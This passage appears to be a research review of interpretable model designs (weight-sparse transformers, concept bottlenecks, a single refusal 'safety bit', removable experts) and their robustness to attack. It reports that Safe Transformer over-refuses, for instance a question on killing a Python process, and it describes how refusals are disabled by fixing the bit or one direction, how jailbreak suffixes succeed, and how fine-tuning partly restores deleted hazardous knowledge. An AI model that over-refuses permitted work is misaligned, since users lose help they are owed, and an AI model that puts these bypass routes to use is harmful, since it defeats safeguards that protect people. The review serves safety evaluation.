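Because of this drawback, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer through "bridges", which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained for accurate translation and for good predictions when one model took over from the other partway through. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect.

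In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, instead of training a sparse model. Each intermediate unit connects a few inputs to a few outputs, and researchers can switch it off to see what it does. The method reached the same accuracy as competing methods with less than 1% of the data they needed, and it worked on one matrix of a model with 27 billion parameters.

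Both approaches let a developer keep using the dense model, so they should not change its robustness, but the readings could still be vulnerable to attack. An attacker can change a sparse autoencoder's feature readings with a single word, and a bridge has nearly the same form as a sparse autoencoder. Nobody appears to have tested whether bridges share this weakness.

### How many weights can be explained?

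In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a meaning across all of a model's training text, not only within one task. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark".

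To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not, and measured how much of the lost performance came back each time. If the first test recovers 80% of the loss and the second 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text. The strictest count required the score to hold reliably on ten new samples of text.

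| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Among weights whose removal had a large effect, up to 20% to 30% had a reliable rule in the sparse models, compared with 0% to 3% in the dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and the new samples came from the same kind of text as the old ones. The SAE feature for "living room" also had an accurate description on familiar text, but it failed in French.

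### One attack, which also works on dense models

The only published robustness evidence on weight-sparse transformers seems to come from Gao and colleagues' study of how a model counts brackets. The model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its circuit for this task detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

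Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long nested list would make the model close one bracket too few, and it did. They also made the model close one too many by placing a comment with unmatched opening brackets before a simple list.

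The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that studying a readable circuit can reveal a real weakness, and that dense models can share that weakness. It does not show which kind of model is easier to attack, because nobody searched for attacks on both with equal effort. An attacker could also study a readable model to find inputs that fool a dense one.

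There appear to be no other adversarial, distribution-shift or jailbreak tests of these models. A jailbreak test would currently show little, because the models are trained only to continue Python code and have no refusals to bypass. The mixed results on sparse weights in image classifiers do not settle whether sparsity makes these models more robust.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak" or "striped wing", and then chooses a class from those predictions alone. The concept layer has one unit per concept, so its units are monosemantic by design, provided that they learn the intended concepts. This does not necessarily reduce superposition in earlier layers.

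Earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks make networks more robust. One found that they improved accuracy under weak and moderate attacks, while another found that small changes to an image could easily alter the predicted concepts. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict partly to different kinds of disturbance. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck built on the same network, using artificial images from a generator. They could disturb the generator's input, which changes the image continuously, or switch named concepts on and off.

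In optimised attacks on generated bird images, the bottleneck model was more robust than the ordinary network when the attacker changed the generator's input, but less robust when the attacker changed the concepts. Under random disturbances of every strength, it changed its answer more often than the ordinary network. Only one of these differences, with five of 15 concepts flipped, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On an easier task with ten classes, both models were almost perfectly stable.

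Lower robustness to concept changes may not be a fault. Flipping five of a bird's 15 concepts can turn the picture into one of another species, and a good classifier should then change its answer, but the tests counted every change as a failure. They also used only generated images on which the two models had agreed, and did not include standard attacks on pixels. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) tests such attacks on a related design, which also predicts classes from recognised concepts.

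*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) reports a gain in robustness that is mathematically impossible. Sridhar trained a concept bottleneck on 15 bird species and calculated the smallest change to its 312 concept values that would switch the predicted species. A new training penalty reportedly raised this distance from 0.46 to over 4,200 while reducing accuracy by 2.2%, but the paper's own results show accuracy falling from 72.2% to 61.6% at that setting. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of values can be more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. As long as the model still assigns different images to different species, a change no larger than that is always enough to switch the prediction. At a milder setting, the reported distance was 14.3, which is at least possible, and accuracy was 70.2%.

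All of these tests concern images. No jailbreak test of a language model with a concept bottleneck appears to have been published.

### A single bit for refusal

*Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) deliberately concentrates a safety function in one place, a module inserted halfway through Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model. The module reads the whole prompt and sets a "safety bit" to 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe, and the upper layers use this bit when generating the answer.

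They trained the module to classify 36,000 prompts, half of them unsafe. They then trained the upper layers on ordinary prompts, each paired with a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and with a refusal when it was 0. Since the prompt was the same in both cases, the model had to learn to follow the bit. This gives one unit a clear meaning and makes refusal depend on it, but leaves the rest of the model's representation largely unchanged.

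The table shows the results on prompts written to test for both too much and too little refusal.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Model sets the bit | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Bit fixed at "safe" | 95.2% | 39.0% |
| Bit fixed at "unsafe" | 0% | 100% |

The bit clearly controls refusal, but the classifier behind it is crude. It rejected a question about how to "kill" a Python process, and the model refused about two-thirds of the harmless requests. Accuracy also fell, from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU.

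Feng and colleagues tested Safe Transformer with four fixed ways of phrasing harmful requests, three of them jailbreak templates. Averaged over three sets of requests, the success rate fell from 24.1% for the original model to about 2.2% for Safe Transformer. The abstract's figure of 0% to 0.7% leaves out the hardest case, in which adversarially written requests with an added suffix still succeeded 18.6% to 20.4% of the time. The original model, after ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers, complied with only 5.8% of those requests. Its average success rate of 16.6% was much worse than Safe Transformer's, but its fine-tuning included no unsafe prompts, so the comparison does not show how much Safe Transformer's bit contributed.

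None of the attacks involved searching for text that would flip the bit. This would be the most important test, because fixing the bit at "safe" cut refusals of harmful requests from 99.5% to 39%. The model's original safety training is only a weak backup.

### Removable experts

Concentrating a function in fewer parts of a model also makes it easier to remove, which helps when the function is hazardous. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026; not the group that linked sparse activations to harder tasks) tried in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* to move dangerous knowledge into parts of a model that a developer can delete before release.

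Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from existing experts that are used more for hazardous texts than for general texts. Further training on hazardous texts updates only the new experts, while training on general texts updates only the original ones. Additional loss terms train the router to route the two kinds of text separately. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light "unlearning" step, which disrupts the remaining model's internal representation of hazardous texts.

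The hazard score below is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25%. The model is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

| Treatment | Hazard score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no unlearning | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Unlearning only, on the original model | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4% | 77.2% |
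| The same model after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts in place, which were then deleted | 42.8% | 78.7% |

Deleting the new experts removed only part of the knowledge, because the rest of the model still held much of it. Putting them back after the unlearning step restored the knowledge, raising the score from 32.4% to 80.8%. In another model, deleting the new experts lowered the hazard score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at about 79%. Most of the decline in MMLU came from biology and health questions, so much of the lost ability was in related subjects.

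The last two rows of the table matter most for openly released models. Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8%, which compares well with 78.3% for the best earlier unlearning method after the same fine-tuning. But to get that result, the developer must do the fine-tuning before deleting the experts. Someone who downloads the finished model and fine-tunes it gets 63.0%, even though the fine-tuning data excluded life-science material. This is still better than the 78.8% reached with unlearning alone, but the removal is far from permanent. Fine-tuning on biology texts would be a harder test, but the main experiments include neither that nor jailbreaks.

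REX makes a function depend on fewer components, but it doesn't make those components readable. An expert can store hazardous knowledge in units that are as polysemantic as any others.

### Measured and inferred side effects

Legibility training could improve safety in some ways and weaken it in others. The evidence for each effect varies.

| Possible side effect | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Less interference | Inferred | Nobody appears to have measured feature overlap in these models |
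| Easier auditing | Measured on simple tasks | Smaller circuits, more weights with reliable rules, one weakness predicted from a circuit |
| Easier repair | Mostly inferred | Edits changed a model's answers as intended, but no study repaired a flaw this way |
| Fewer backups for a safety function | Measured for the safety bit, inferred for weight-sparse models | Fixing one bit disables most refusals |
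| Easier editing by anyone with the weights | Measured for the safety bit, inferred elsewhere | The same experiment |
| Lost capability | Measured | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, or lower test scores |

Sparse weights do not guarantee low interference. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units represents 10,000 features, each connected to four randomly chosen units with equal strength, positive or negative. Each unit then serves about 40 features, and each feature shares a unit with about 156 others. Two features that share one unit overlap by 1/4. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.05 can move one feature's reading by about

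0.05 × (1 + 156 × 1/4) = 2.

Without overlap, the reading would move by 0.05. If the same features had random dense directions, each would overlap with every other by about 0.025 on average, and the attacker could move the reading by nearly 13. Sparse connections make this attack about six times weaker. As with the packings compared earlier, this advantage disappears if the limit is on the overall length of the change.

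The lack of backups is a more direct concern. Deleting the small circuits in Gao and colleagues' models severely impaired performance on the corresponding tasks, so the rest of the network could not fully replace them. Some duplication remained in the bracket-counting model, where a later layer repeated much of an earlier layer's work and strengthened its signal. The researchers could remove the later layer from the circuit only by scaling up the earlier signal, so the earlier layer could not replace it without adjustment. A refusal circuit trained in the same way might be equally easy to disable, unless training also blocked parts of it at random or in turn, as the defences in the previous section do.

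It is less clear how much readable internals would help an attacker who already has the weights, because disabling one direction already stops most refusals in many ordinary chat models. A labelled safety bit would only save the attacker the work of finding that direction. Readable internals might help more with functions that are hard to locate in dense models.

The most useful missing comparison is of how well sparse and dense models with the same loss resist attacks. Researchers could already make it on a small scale, because Gao and colleagues released their sparse models and circuits. For each of the 20 tasks, researchers could search for small changes to the input code that reverse a model's answer, using the same attack budget for both kinds of model. Disabling parts of each circuit and repeating the search would show whether a lack of backups makes the sparse models easier to attack.
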